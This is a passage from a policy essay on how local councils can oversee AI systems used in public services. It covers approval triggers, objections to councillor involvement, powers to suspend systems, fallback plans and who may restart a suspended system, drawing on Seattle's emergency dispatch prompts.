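Finally, councillors should be told when staff checks stop working. They may have approved a benefits tool because officers would review each refusal. If tests with planted errors later show that officers catch only a third of mistakes, or if the workload has doubled and officers no longer open the payslips, the council is no longer running the system they approved.

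| Trigger | Would Seattle have met it? | What staff could do until councillors vote |
|---|---|---|
| First use in a high-stakes service | Yes | Run the software without showing dispatchers its prompts |
| Change in what the system does | Yes, in December 2023 | Keep using it only to check completed calls |
| Errors above the limit | Yes, if missing data counts | Follow up a sample of diverted calls |
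| Evidence of unequal treatment | Unknown, though the 2019 memo gave a warning | Compare results by language, accent and disability |
| Failure of the staff check | Unknown, as nobody measured it | Plant test calls and record what dispatchers do |

In an English council, the cabinet or a committee could hold the "councillors' vote" on most of these decisions at a public meeting, after a scrutiny committee has examined the proposal. The full council would vote when the change needs new money or alters a policy that only it can approve, such as the council tax reduction scheme.

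### Objections to involving councillors

#### Councillors aren't experts

Most councillors can't judge how a speech model works, but they can hear from people who can, as they do before approving budgets for bridges. The useful questions about an AI system often require no technical knowledge. For example, Seattle's committee asked what happened to people after the transfer, and the department had no answer.

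Councillors may lack the expertise to notice what is missing from the evidence staff present. The April report gave them a description that its own appendix contradicted. An independent reviewer would help, as Seattle's auditor did with the dispatch software, and a small district council could share one with its neighbours. The paper for councillors should be short and state what the system does to a resident, how often it is wrong, who checks it and what the council would do without it.

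If councillors are poorly informed, their vote could become a formality, like an officer approving sixty refusals from a list. Ben Green's proposal for democratic approval has the same weakness, since a public body can win approval for oversight that doesn't work. Councillors would judge a system better if they approved it for a fixed period, such as a year, and saw its results before renewing it.

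#### Councillors are too slow

Waiting for a committee that may meet only every six weeks or so can do harm if the system would have helped people. Seattle's ambulances were under real pressure in 2023, but the city had been working with Corti for at least four years by then, so waiting for one more meeting would have added little to the total time.

During the wait, staff could also run the software without showing its prompts to dispatchers, and record what it would have told them. Councillors would then see how often it disagreed with dispatchers and, if staff followed up with some of the callers, which was right. For small changes, such as correcting a phone number, councillors could delegate approval to a named senior officer, who would report each change at the next meeting.

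A council vote is more useful before the contract is signed. Seattle's nurse line had been running since 2022, but committee members had to ask for tracking data in the next contract. They could have made the data a condition of signing the first one.

#### Councillors shouldn't decide individual cases

Councillors should not be able to reverse an individual resident's refusal, because they might do so for a friend or a loyal voter, and residents who don't know a councillor would lose out. Councillors can already pass on a resident's complaint and ask an officer to look again, which leaves the decision with the officer.

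The triggers above concern the system as a whole rather than individual cases. If five constituents show a councillor that they were refused because the software treated their weekly payslips as monthly ones, the officer should reconsider those five cases. The councillor should ask how many other households the fault has affected and whether the software should keep running.

Councillors can also vote in response to headlines instead of evidence. They might ban a system after one terrible case even though it has prevented several others, or keep a popular system despite evidence of bias because the people it harms have little political influence. Setting the error limits before launch reduces this risk, because councillors then have to publicly explain any departure from their own rule.

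### Who can switch a system off?

No one should have to wait for a committee when software is sending people to the wrong place. The EDPS recommends a "stop-the-line" power that would let even junior staff suspend a system. The council should make sure staff can use it at any hour without the supplier's permission.

Switching off an AI system is safe only if something can take over its work. Turning off Snohomish County's phone assistant during the storm on its launch day would have left many callers waiting. A council that has cut its contact centre because the assistant worked well may no longer be able to switch it off. A council's approval of an AI system should therefore include a fallback plan, such as a recorded message with emergency numbers and a list of staff who can be called in, and staff should practise using it.

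Seattle's prompts would be much easier to suspend, because dispatchers decided these calls without them until December 2023. Suspending them would mean more work for ambulance crews. If the prompts caused the whole 32% rise in nurse-line calls, about a quarter of the calls now going to the nurse line (32 of every 132) would need another response. The city could turn the prompts off in alternate weeks and follow up callers from both sets of weeks to learn whether the prompts send people to the nurse line who shouldn't be there. Ambulance crews would then carry only part of the extra load.

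Fewer people should be able to restart a system than to stop it. A manager could restart an assistant that answers questions about bin days once someone has corrected the timetable. But if staff have suspended a system in a high-stakes service because of serious errors or unequal treatment, the councillors who approved it should decide whether it returns, after seeing what went wrong and what has changed. Staff should tell them about the suspension within a day or so and publish the reason, leaving out personal details. A long suspension also needs a review date, because staff could otherwise leave the system off indefinitely and so end a service that councillors had voted for.
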